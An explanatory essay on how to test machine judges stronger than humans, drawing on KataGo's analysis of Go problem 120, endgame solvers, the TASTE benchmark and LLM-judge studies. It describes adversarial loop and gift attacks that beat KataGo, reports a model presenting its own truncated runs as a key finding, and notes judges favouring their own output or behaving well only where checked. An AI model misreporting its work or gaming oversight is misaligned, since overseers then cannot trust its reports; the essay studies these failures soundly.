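| Second alternative | 11.1 points | 89.8% |
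| Third alternative | 11.6 points | 90.5% |

The move White played loses by the smallest margin but also gives White the smallest chance of winning. xela tentatively suggested that the alternatives give up points for complications in which Black might go wrong. An annotator would praise White's move if they measured mistakes in points but criticise it if they measured them in winning chances.

The players also disagreed about Shusaku's thickness. According to KataGo, he often lost part of his early lead by the middle of the game. Fairbairn suggested that Shusaku was giving up some of his lead to build thick positions that would help him later. Knotwilg replied that the lead should then have grown back steadily, whereas it often returned all at once, when the opponent made a mistake. Fairbairn answered that thick positions cause such mistakes, because even top professionals find them hard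 to evaluate. KataGo's scores fit both accounts. Deciding between them would require comparing how often the same opponents made mistakes against Shusaku and against other players.

Professional comments and program evaluations often lack reasons. In *Reviewing Lee Sedol's commented games with KataGo*, the player CDavis7M quoted an old professional comment calling a move "Incomprehensible". KataGo estimated the loss from that move at 0.2 percentage points. Another player, kvasir, pointed out that the professional and the program both rated something else higher, with no obvious reason given in either case.

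### The hardest problem in Go

Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, head of one of Japan's Go schools, compiled a collection of problems called *Igo Hatsuyoron* in 1713 to train his best students. Problem 120 fills the whole board, with 141 stones in place and Black to move. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Modern players didn't know of it until 1982, when Fujisawa Hideyuki published it after an old copy was found. His study group spent 1,000 hours on it. Three amateurs, Thomas Redecker, Joachim Meinhardt and Harry Fearnley, then challenged the professional solutions in a 2011 book, and by 2015 their analysis ran to about 1,100 pages. In their best line, Black wins by 3 points.

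No answer from Dosetsu survives to check this against. Redecker notes in *The most difficult problem ever. Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (2024) that the old text normally gives the first player and the intended result, but for this problem it gives only the first player, Black.

Engines that could beat any professional did very badly on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*. *Artificial Intelligence and Igo Hatsuyōron 120* (Redecker, 2019) gives three reasons. First, the problem depends on huge capturing races, in which each of two groups can survive only by capturing the other, and neural networks handle large races poorly. Second, its shapes are so rare that they had probably never appeared in the networks' training data. Third, an engine's network does not learn during a search, so what the search finds in one line of play does not improve the network's judgement of the next. Engines also have trouble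 with long fights and odd shapes in ordinary games, and KataGo has lost such games to an adversarial program that set a trap a human would easily see.

*Deep-Learning the Hardest Go Problem in the World* (2019), a post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, describes how KataGo's developer trained the program on problem 120. KataGo normally learns by playing games against itself from an empty board. For one week, on 28 graphics processors, it instead started about 70 percent of its games from positions in the problem. The rest were mostly ordinary games, to keep its general play strong. About a sixth of the problem games began from the original position, and the others from positions in human analyses or in KataGo's own preferred lines. The developer kept adjusting the komi to the value KataGo currently rated as fair, so that a single point could decide who won.

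KataGo received these positions without the human verdicts on them, and it reached its evaluations by playing games. Its later agreement with the analysts is still not fully independent, because their work largely determined which positions it practised.

KataGo confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found. The most striking was Redecker's guzumi, a clumsy-looking move that destroys three points of White's territory. For much of the week KataGo favoured a complicated fight that Meinhardt had discovered, until it found White's refutation. It began to recommend the guzumi strongly only in the last day or two. It also corrected various side lines, without changing the result.

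Three new moves for White did change the result. Redecker (2020), in *White Will Capture Immediately*, counted the effect of one of them point by point. Near the end of the old solution, White could finish in two ways, losing by 3 points or by 5, and chose the first. At move 94, KataGo had White threaten a single black stone. In the second finish, this destroys five points of Black's territory and captures one stone, but White loses two points elsewhere. The net gain is 5 + 1 − 2 = 4 points, so the loss by 5 becomes a loss by 1, and White now prefers the second finish.

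Another of KataGo's moves, an ugly one in the left centre, gained one more point and made the game a draw, according to the count Redecker posted in 2019 under the name Cassandra. With the third, a cut in the upper left corner, White won by 1 or 2 points. Given the moves, anyone who knows the rules can check this arithmetic, but it is much harder to check that neither side had a better move at any point.

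### How people corrected the new solution

The professional Michael Redmond gave a preliminary analysis of KataGo's lines, and the amateurs tried to break them. Meinhardt found a reply for Black that saved a point and that KataGo had not considered. Redecker suspected that the search was missing the move because the players could fill in the capturing race in so many different orders. When he played out the rest of the race first and ran KataGo again, it chose Meinhardt's move, as he reports in *KataGo's Bad Shape Move Again* (2019).

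Scoring rules caused a subtler error. The 2019 version of KataGo used area scoring, the Chinese method, which counts a player's stones on the board as well as the surrounded points. In this problem, two lines that differ by one point under Japanese rules can score the same under area scoring, so KataGo's scoring did not favor the better one. Sergei Danilov, a strong amateur, later found a move that gained White a point under Japanese rules only, and the group now regards its 2019 solution as mistaken.

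A longer run followed on two consumer graphics cards, with a version of KataGo that could use Japanese scoring. In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Friday9i describes sending new versions to Redecker, who looked for positions the program misjudged. KataGo then practised those positions until it handled them properly, and Redecker looked for more. After 11 months, in February 2022, the main line had 205 moves and White won by 1 point. The margin is 2 if White had captured a black stone before the problem begins, which would explain why the board has 71 white stones and only 70 black.

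According to the group's website, KataGo found this line in less than four months, and it did not change during seven more months of training and deliberate attempts to overturn it. This is better evidence than the original week provided, particularly because someone who knew the problem well was looking for mistakes throughout. It is not a proof, and the group accepts that it may have missed a crucial move.

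### Fair komi on a small board

Fair komi is the number of points that would make the game a draw if both sides played perfectly. For decades, most analysts thought it was 9 on a 7 by 7 board. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) puts it at 8 under Japanese rules, but still at 9 under Chinese rules.

Earlier analysts had missed a cut that White can play at move 12. If Black captures the cutting stone, a later White move nearby becomes a threat that Black has to answer. Without the cut, Black could ignore that move and still capture it. If Black resists the cut instead, a very complicated fight follows. Because the cut works, White can choose a quiet opening move that most earlier analyses had rejected, and lose by 8 points instead of 9.

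In 2011, Chou and colleagues used a program to analyse 7 by 7 Go, and it found the critical lines. They did not publish who would play last in each line, which usually accounts for the difference between Chinese and Japanese scores, so nobody noticed that the opening was better for White under Japanese rules.

To look for oversights of this kind, KataGo's developers built a large tree of positions. At each position they selected, they banned the move the program rated best and made it search the others, so that it could not skip a good move that looked bad at first. The main lines hardly changed even as the tree grew to 50 times its earlier size. The developers suspect that most of these lines are perfect play, but they say that they have not solved the game and that the tree almost certainly contains mistakes. Some endgames can be solved exactly, and *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller,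 2025) compared the program with a perfect solver on such endgames.

### What professionals did next

Strong programs have also changed how people play. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They judged each move by using a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's choice. These estimates used 58 billion simulated game patterns.

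Professionals made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues conclude that AI may have improved human play partly by encouraging players to try unfamiliar moves.

Riis's complaint about the chess rankings applies here in a weaker form. Unlike Crafty, the engine used in this study was much stronger than the players it judged, so agreeing with it is better evidence of good play. But by the end of the period players were studying with engines, so some of the improvement could come from memorising engine moves, for example in the opening, without understanding them. Separately analysing positions where players could no longer rely on preparation would help show how much of the improvement came from their own judgement.

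## How to test a judge stronger than yourself

When Shin and colleagues used a Go program to judge millions of professional moves, no professional was strong enough to check its verdicts one by one. People can still test such a judge by making it compete, comparing its verdicts with exact answers or with those of other judges, giving it more computing time, and recording its predictions.

### Head-to-head results

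A match shows who plays better, even to spectators who don't understand the moves. It can also prove that someone made a mistake. The mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp, who developed an exact theory of some Go endgames, once set up a plausible endgame position and beat a Japanese champion from it. Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, recounts that Berlekamp then switched sides and won again. With perfect play, the same position can't be a win for both sides, so an onlooker could tell from the results alone that the champion had made a mistake in at least one of the two games.

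Winning does not show how close the winner is to perfect play. Awari is a board game in which players move seeds around a ring of pits. Romein and Bal solved it completely in 2002, and Husna and Müller cite the finding that the two top programs had played a correct move only 82 and 87 percent of the time, although people had assumed both were almost perfect.

Outside games, we often can't compare experts by watching them compete. To compare two radiologists, for example, someone who knows the right answers has to score their readings.

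### Endgame tablebases

In chess, a tablebase provides the right answers for positions with few pieces. A program computes it backwards from finished games:

1. List every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, with each side to move. Mark checkmates as lost for the side to move and stalemates as drawn.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
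3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Neither side can force a win in the positions that remain, so they are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, which the program looks up in a table it has already built.

If White has a king on b6 and a rook on h8, and Black has only a king on b8, Black is checkmated, so the program marks the position as lost for Black. If the rook is on h1 instead and it is White's turn, White can checkmate by moving it to h8, so the program marks that position as won for White. If Black's king is on a8, the rook is still on h1 and it is Black's turn, Black's only legal move is to b8. That leads to the position already marked as won for White, so the program can mark this one as lost for Black without estimating who stands better.

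A second programmer can check the finished table without being good at chess. Their program only has to confirm that every position marked as a win has a move to a position the opponent loses sooner, and that no position marked as a loss has a move that avoids the loss. People can therefore trust a winning line that is far too long for them to understand.

One of these lines overturned an old belief about endings with two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Kling and Horwitz published a defence in which the knight stays beside its king near a corner, and for more than a century players generally believed that it secured a draw. In 1983 Ken Thompson computed the ending and showed that the bishops usually win, though they may need as many as 66 moves. The defence only delays the loss, but that can still save a game in practice, because a player may claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture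 or a pawn move.

Researchers also use tablebases to test engines. Husna and Müller describe an earlier study of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing itself. More training and deeper search each helped it find more of the best moves, but some difficult endings with only five pieces were still far beyond its strongest network, even with a deep search. This kind of test can't be extended to most positions, because each extra piece multiplies the number of arrangements a tablebase must cover by up to 64.

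### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no endgame tablebases, but Müller's exact solver handles endgames in which safe stones divide the contested parts of the board into separate regions. It analyses each region by itself and works out how much each move would improve the position. If one move's gain dominates all the others, that move is optimal and the solver plays it without searching further.

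Husna and Müller started from endgame problems in a book by Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. The solver played out some of these problems perfectly to produce more positions, and KataGo then played White against it. By Husna's count, KataGo kept the win in 109 of 120 games, or 90.8 percent. The solver won all 120 when it played White. KataGo also won all 333 games in another set that started from easier positions.

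KataGo made at least one proven mistake in each of the 11 losses, always when most of the board was already settled. Husna suggests that KataGo has trouble with long corridors of empty points. The mistakes were small, since half a point decided each game.

The 90.8 percent figure is a success rate for whole games. On single moves from nearly the same positions, KataGo was right 98.3 percent of the time after a short search. An error rate of 1.7 percent per move would lose about 9 percent of games if each contained five or six moves where a mistake would matter. Neither figure measures KataGo's accuracy in the middle of a game, where people most want its opinion of a famous move.

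### Agreement and longer search

When no exact answer exists, people often ask a second judge. Suppose two judges are each right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions and err independently. In 100 questions, both will be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so when they agree, they are right on 64 of 68 questions, or 94 percent. But if the second judge is a copy of the first, they always agree and are still right only 80 percent of the time. Most pairs of AI systems fall between these extremes, because systems built in similar ways share some of their errors. For example, KataGo and ELF both overlooked the same move in Otake's 1971 game.

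Another test is to let the judge search longer and see whether its verdict changes. Husna and Müller raised KataGo's search limit from 100 visits per move to 102,400, where a visit is one pass through the tree of possible moves. With a strong network, KataGo made fewer mistakes at first as the limit rose, then more. In one problem it settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits, but switched to a losing one when it searched longer.

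A verdict can also be stable and wrong. In one position, KataGo with a weaker network chose the same wrong move at every search length. The strong network never solved that position either, but it switched between four different moves. A judge that changes its verdict must have been wrong at least once, but one that never changes its verdict may have a blind spot that more searching can't fix.

### Calibration

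Some questions can't be answered now but will be later, such as whether a patient's lump is cancer. People can write down the judge's predictions and wait for the answers. A judge is calibrated if about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence turn out to be right, and likewise at other levels of confidence.

Calibration isn't enough by itself. If half the answers turn out to be yes, a judge that always says "50 percent" is perfectly calibrated and useless. The Brier score also takes account of how informative the predictions are:

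Brier score = the average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A judge that always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A judge that gives its answers with 90 percent confidence and is right nine times in ten averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

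A judge can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong on one type of question. In a solved Go endgame, KataGo's estimated chance of winning should be close to 100 percent after a winning move and close to zero after a losing one. In one of Husna and Müller's problems, KataGo gave every move it evaluated less than a 40 percent chance of winning, although one of them wins. In another, it gave losing moves a high chance. Husna and Müller propose measuring KataGo's errors separately for winning and losing moves.

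### When to side with the machine

Suppose an expert and a machine judge give different answers to a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them is right. Let p be the expert's probability of being right on such questions and q the machine's, and suppose that they err independently. The machine alone is right with probability q(1 − p), and the expert alone with probability p(1 − q). Given that they disagree,

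chance that the machine is right = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

If the expert's accuracy p is 0.80 and the machine's accuracy q is 0.95, then in 100 questions the machine alone is right on 19 and the expert alone on 4. The machine is therefore right in 19 of these 23 disagreements, or 83% of them. If q is only 0.85, the machine alone is right on 17 and the expert alone on 12. The machine is still more accurate than the expert, but it is right in only 59% of their disagreements, which is slightly better than a coin toss.

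The more accurate judge has the advantage even if the errors are not independent. The machine's lead in accuracy, q − p, always equals the share of questions that only the machine gets right minus the share that only the expert gets right. If D is the share of questions on which they disagree, then

chance that the machine is right = 1/2 + (q − p) / (2D)

Anyone can measure D by counting disagreements, without knowing who was right. With p at 0.80 and q at 0.85, independent errors make D equal to 0.29, and the machine is right in 59 percent of disputes, as before. If the two disagreed on only 10 percent of questions, the machine would be right in 75 percent of disputes. If they never made the same mistake, D would be 0.35 and the machine would be right in 57 percent.

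When a question has more than two possible answers, the machine is less likely to be right in a disagreement with the expert, because both can be wrong in different ways. With independent errors and the same accuracies of 0.80 and 0.85, its chance of being right could fall from 0.59 to 0.53.

The harder problem is knowing q. People measure it on cases they can check and assume it is the same for the rest, but KataGo's results show that this is risky. With the strong network and a short search, it chose a correct move in 98.3 percent of the positions that came from playing out the problems. In the 22 original problems, where usually only one or two moves win, the figure was 73.6 percent. If these were its accuracies on yes-or-no questions and p stayed at 0.80, the formula would give KataGo a 0.93 chance of being right in a dispute with the expert using the first figure, but only 0.41 using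 the second.

Disputed questions are likely to be harder than average, so a high score on a general test may overstate how far to trust the machine in a dispute. The expert would probably do worse on harder questions too, so p and q should both be measured on questions like the disputed one. A judge might also behave well only where someone can check it, and scores on checkable cases can't be used to detect that.

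### When experts define the right answer

In many fields, the only answers available for measuring q are the experts' own, so a judge loses marks wherever it avoids their mistakes, as in the sandwiching example. If the errors are independent, Guid and Bratko's formula for the chess champions gives the expected score. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the formula becomes

agreement with the expert = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

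When the expert's accuracy p is 0.80, a perfect judge scores 0.80, a judge with accuracy q of 0.95 scores 0.77, and a second expert as accurate as the first scores 0.68. The better judge still scores higher in this case, though the test understates its accuracy.

The second expert can outscore the flawless judge if the experts share their mistakes. If all the experts make the same mistakes, the second expert scores 100 percent and the flawless judge still scores 80. So a judge that scores below human experts on such a test may be worse than they are, or it may be right where they share a mistake.

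### TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested language models on judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a question with no ground truth. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

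The original scores were almost useless as a standard. When one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers from the other pair shared the preference only 53 percent of the time. After the discussions, agreement reached 68 percent for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

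A human would match the experts' labels on these pairs an estimated 77 percent of the time. The estimate comes from comparing each label with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who gave the label. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent of the labels, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41 percent.

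With 92 pairs, someone who guessed every time would usually score between 40 and 60 percent. Small differences between models therefore mean little, and a score slightly below 50 percent could be bad luck. A score well below 40 percent would suggest that a model consistently preferred what the researchers disliked.

### Worse judgement or different judgement

Fable 5 agreed with 60 percent of the labels, and the other researchers agreed with 77 percent. This gap would be good evidence that Fable 5 is the worse judge if every pair had a right answer and everyone erred independently. Under those assumptions, the agreement formula implies that the researchers are right about 87 percent of the time and Fable 5 about 64 percent. If Fable 5 were flawless, 40 percent of the labels would be wrong. The other researchers disagreed with only 23 percent of the labels, so they would have to share the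 labeller's mistake on at least 17 percent of the pairs.

Researchers may well share some mistakes. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) collected 6,749 scientists' ratings of AI-generated ideas and found that the scientists favoured ideas resembling their own. The ten researchers in TASTE came from two organisations, and Baig and colleagues warn that the group's views may not represent the field.

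The models also made errors that have nothing to do with deeper insight. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that changed most tended to score worst. The models also gave too much weight to the question each proposal was written to answer, although they and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on it. When both proposals answered the same question, 42 percent of the models' explanations relied on it. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on the 18 such pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 matched 69 percent of the other 74 labels, which implies that it matched only about 4 of these 18.

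But some disagreements with the researchers would not be errors. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the researchers' disagreements with each other by cause. In 17 percent of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 23 percent they had different expectations, for instance about how widely a technique would work, which an experiment might settle. In another 21 percent they put different weights on importance, novelty and how easy the problem was to make progress on. No experiment could show whose weights were right, and a model that weighed these things differently would score lower without having made a mistake.

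The comparison was also uneven because, as a reader commenting on *TASTE* pointed out, the researchers had discussed their verdicts and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their verdicts. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side had enough time to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48 percent at its lowest setting to 60 percent at its highest.

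Worse judgement is the more likely explanation for much of the gap, given the sensitivity to order and the neglected instruction. But a model with better judgement than the researchers could also have scored below 77 percent, and TASTE could not have identified it.

### Judging by results

Developers can make a judge agree more with experts by training it on the experts' ratings. Evans reports that a fairly small model trained this way beat leading models by up to 27 percent and was nearly as consistent as human peer reviewers. But such a model may also have learned the experts' preference for ideas like their own, so its higher agreement with them is weak evidence that it judges research better.

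Scoring judgement by what happens later avoids some of this difficulty. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure. Researchers decide what to cite, so a judge would be marked wrong for choosing a good paper that the whole field undervalues.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models a snapshot of the literature that ended in 2025 and compared their proposals with papers published in 2026. A proposal that nobody pursued might be a bad idea or a missed opportunity. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This suggests most were bad ideas, but the reviewers might share any blind spot in their field.

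Experimental results are a more independent standard because they show whether an idea works, whatever reviewers think of it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent AI models to find a new training technique as good as one in a paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of that technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

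Even in one field, a model may be better than an expert at one kind of judgement and worse at another. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Running the studies can help settle disputes about design, but it helps less with the choice of questions, because nobody finds out what the rejected questions would have led to.

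## Where a stronger machine judge still goes wrong

KataGo's mistakes in settled endgames were worth half a point, and a casual player would never have noticed them. KataGo has also lost games by more than 100 points through mistakes that an amateur could have avoided.

### Groups of stones that form a loop

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the strongest KataGo network available at the time. KataGo had learned by playing itself, but the attacker learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo and could look up what KataGo's network would do in any position. Training the attacker took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

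The first attacker exploited a scoring technicality by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker still had a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo then scored nothing for that territory under the computer rules in use. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo to forbid early passes, then trained a new attacker that beat the patched version by capturing stones.

The attacker places a small group in an area that KataGo controls, where the group looks dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that forms a closed loop. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, goes through one such game in *Game analysis*. KataGo put its chance of winning above 90 percent by move 9, and until move 189 it could have saved the loop with a simple move. Pelrine thinks that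 even someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move.

The attacker loses to amateurs at Go. Yet it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would beat the attacker. Elo ratings can't describe this circle because they put every player on a single scale.

Longer search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, yet the attacker won 95.7 percent of games against the patched version. Against the unpatched version with 10 million visits, it won 72 percent. *Game analysis* also lists positions in which KataGo failed to find the right move after a billion visits.

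Only some of this matters to someone using KataGo as a judge. KataGo's high estimate of its chance of winning was correct while a simple move could still save the loop. The estimate became wrong when it stayed high after no move could save the loop. In another game, the estimate went from 91 percent to below 1 percent, back above 99, and then down, up and down again within 25 moves. Even someone who knew no Go could have seen from those swings that the estimates needed checking.

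### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with loops. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against them:

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
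|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Loop | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve loops, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones in a place where KataGo would normally capture one stone in return immediately. That recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so the attacker gets an extra turn and rescues a group that should have died. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, giving up the two stones would have gained KataGo nothing.

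*Positional adversarial training* reports that Pelrine learned to carry out these attacks by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with a loop at 512 visits per move, and three to beat it with a larger loop at 4,096 visits. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo had a single visit per move, and his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. People can therefore exploit the loop weakness reliably, but they mostly need a machine to carry out the gift attack.

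Tseng and colleagues tried two further defences. In the first, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the defended version, won 81 percent at 512 visits. In the second, they built a Go program around a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, and it also lost to loops. They suspect that self-play causes this weakness. When both players misjudge loops in the same way, neither punishes the other's mistake, so the program has little to learn from. Their tests stop at the May 2024 network, so they don't show how later versions would do.

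Self-play had also failed to prepare KataGo for problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, but a week of practice on that one problem helped a lot. But loops come in many variations, and training on some did not carry over reliably to others, even though people find them all about equally easy to handle.

### Fortresses in chess

A chess engine can misjudge a position that a beginner understands completely. One example is a fortress, where one side has extra material but can't make progress because the defender has a safe arrangement and can keep moving back and forth.

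For example, suppose White has a king, a pawn on the h-file and a bishop that moves on light squares, and Black has only a king, in the corner on h8. The game is a draw, even though White is a bishop and a pawn ahead. White needs to promote the pawn on h8, which is a dark square, so the bishop can never attack it. Black can keep stepping out of the corner and back, and White's king can't keep Black out of h8 because two kings may never stand next to each other. If White takes away every square around the corner while Black's king is on h8, the result is stalemate.

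This position has only four pieces, so a tablebase gives the right answer. An engine can still misjudge fortresses that have too many pieces for a tablebase. The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows one where White has extra pieces, including rooks, but can't break through. Black doesn't have to capture anything and can move the king around for the rest of the game. Stockfish rated the position clearly winning for White.

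The engine makes this mistake because White keeps the extra material in every line of the search, so every line ends in a position that scores well for White. Nothing in the search shows that White is making no progress until it reaches the draw under the 50-move rule, which takes 100 plies (50 moves by each side). A search 50 plies deep would first reach that draw after the players had shuffled their pieces for about 25 moves each. Stockfish's network probably inherits some of the problem, since its developers trained it on the scores of fairly shallow searches.

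The post also describes a puzzle in which a line the engine rated as winning led to a drawn fortress when played out move by move. The record of that position has been lost, so nobody can check it. The post doesn't specify which version of Stockfish rated the other position, and a commenter mentions recent progress on fortresses, so a current engine may rate it correctly.

A Stockfish score is supposed to reflect the engine's chances against an equal copy of itself, so a winning score is wrong if two copies would draw the position. Anyone can show the error by having the engine play both sides to the draw. This test is less useful for KataGo's loops, because both copies would misjudge the loop and the result might depend on which one made the first mistake.

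### Language models judging their own work

Another weakness of language models as judges is that they often judge their own work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recently tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In the first round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning research. Each model received about as much context as a new employee and had one attempt with no human help. The graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. The two best models met 65 percent of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

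A second report in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. It found that none of them met the employee standard, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

Favouritism would explain that preference, but so would poor judgement. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and limited their output to so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge that made the same mistake would approve of that report whoever had written it.

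*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether a judge favours its own answers or has difficulty with hard questions. It compares how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answers in 40 of 100 cases and the other model's in 37 of 100. Only 3 percentage points can then be put down to favouritism, and the rest comes from difficulty with hard questions. Epoch's finding would need a comparison of this kind before anyone could call it favouritism. The judge passes inferior work in both cases, so the practical damage is the same.

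Other measurements suggest that some favouritism is real. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares judges with several reference models instead of with human verdicts. It gives the name "Machiavellian Judges" to those that can recognise quality yet still favour their own output. Greater ability may not remove this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that the more advanced of 20 models studied by Jinming Yang and colleagues were no less biased than the others, and sometimes more so. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) traces part of the bias to a model's writing style and to the data used late in its training.

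*Beyond the Surface* took its standard of quality from three other language models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. This is much cheaper than asking people, but it works only if those three don't share the preferences of the judge they are used to check.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that using a different model as the judge only partly removes favouritism, because judges also favour models that resemble them.

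Measuring resemblance takes some care. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions even if they have nothing in common. Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They call this measure CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models would choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, if each chose at random according to the probabilities it gives the options. If one model gives two options 90 and 10 percent and the other gives them 80 and 20, they agree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For chance agreement, let a and b be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option:

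chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (number of options − 1)

The second term is the chance that both happen to choose the same wrong option. With four options and both averages at 0.9, chance agreement is about 0.813. If the observed agreement is 0.90, the similarity is 0.087/0.187, or about 0.46. A similarity of zero means the models agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

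Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions, without an answer key. They measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family as 71 percent correct and the larger Llama-3.1-70B as 67 percent correct, although the small model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model 51 percent.

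Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, so some of that correlation arises because the models similar to the judge deserve their higher marks. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine.

They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Faulty answer keys could account for part of this trend, because when a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as having made the same mistake. All the models in the judging experiment are now old, and newer ones may differ. Still, if the trend has continued, a second opinion from another leading model is less useful than it used to be.

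To see how much shared mistakes matter, suppose three judges each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 80 right. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be right on about 51 questions and wrong on about one, so when all three agree, they are right more than 98 percent of the time.

Now suppose that 15 of each judge's 20 mistakes are on the same 15 questions, and that the other five are on questions the other two judges get right. The three judges agree on 85 questions and are right on 70 of these, or 82 percent, compared with 80 percent for a single judge on all 100 questions. A majority vote gets 85 of the 100 right, because it corrects the mistakes that only one judge makes. It can't correct the 15 that all three make, and the judges' answers don't show which 15 those are.

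Go programs have this problem too. The loop attack that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo also worked unchanged against other superhuman programs. Someone who doubted KataGo's evaluation of a loop and checked it with another program might well have got the same wrong answer.

### What is left for human experts

A human expert can improve on a stronger machine's judgements just by making different mistakes. Suppose we add to the three machine judges an expert who is also right on 80 percent of questions but errs independently of them. Of the 85 questions on which the machines agree, the expert will agree with them on about 56 that they got right and 3 that they got wrong. When all four agree, they are therefore right 95 percent of the time, up from 82 percent for the three machines alone, whereas adding a fourth machine that makes the same mistakes would not have helped.

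On the other 26 of those 85 questions, the expert disagrees with the machines, which are right on 14 and wrong on 12. The expert's objection shows that a question needs more work but doesn't settle it. In chess and Go, the expert can set up the position and have the engine play it out, or play the critical moves by hand and see whether the evaluation changes. Redecker did this with problem 120, and Pelrine did it with loops. Both knew which kinds of position to distrust, which they would not have learned from the engine's output alone.

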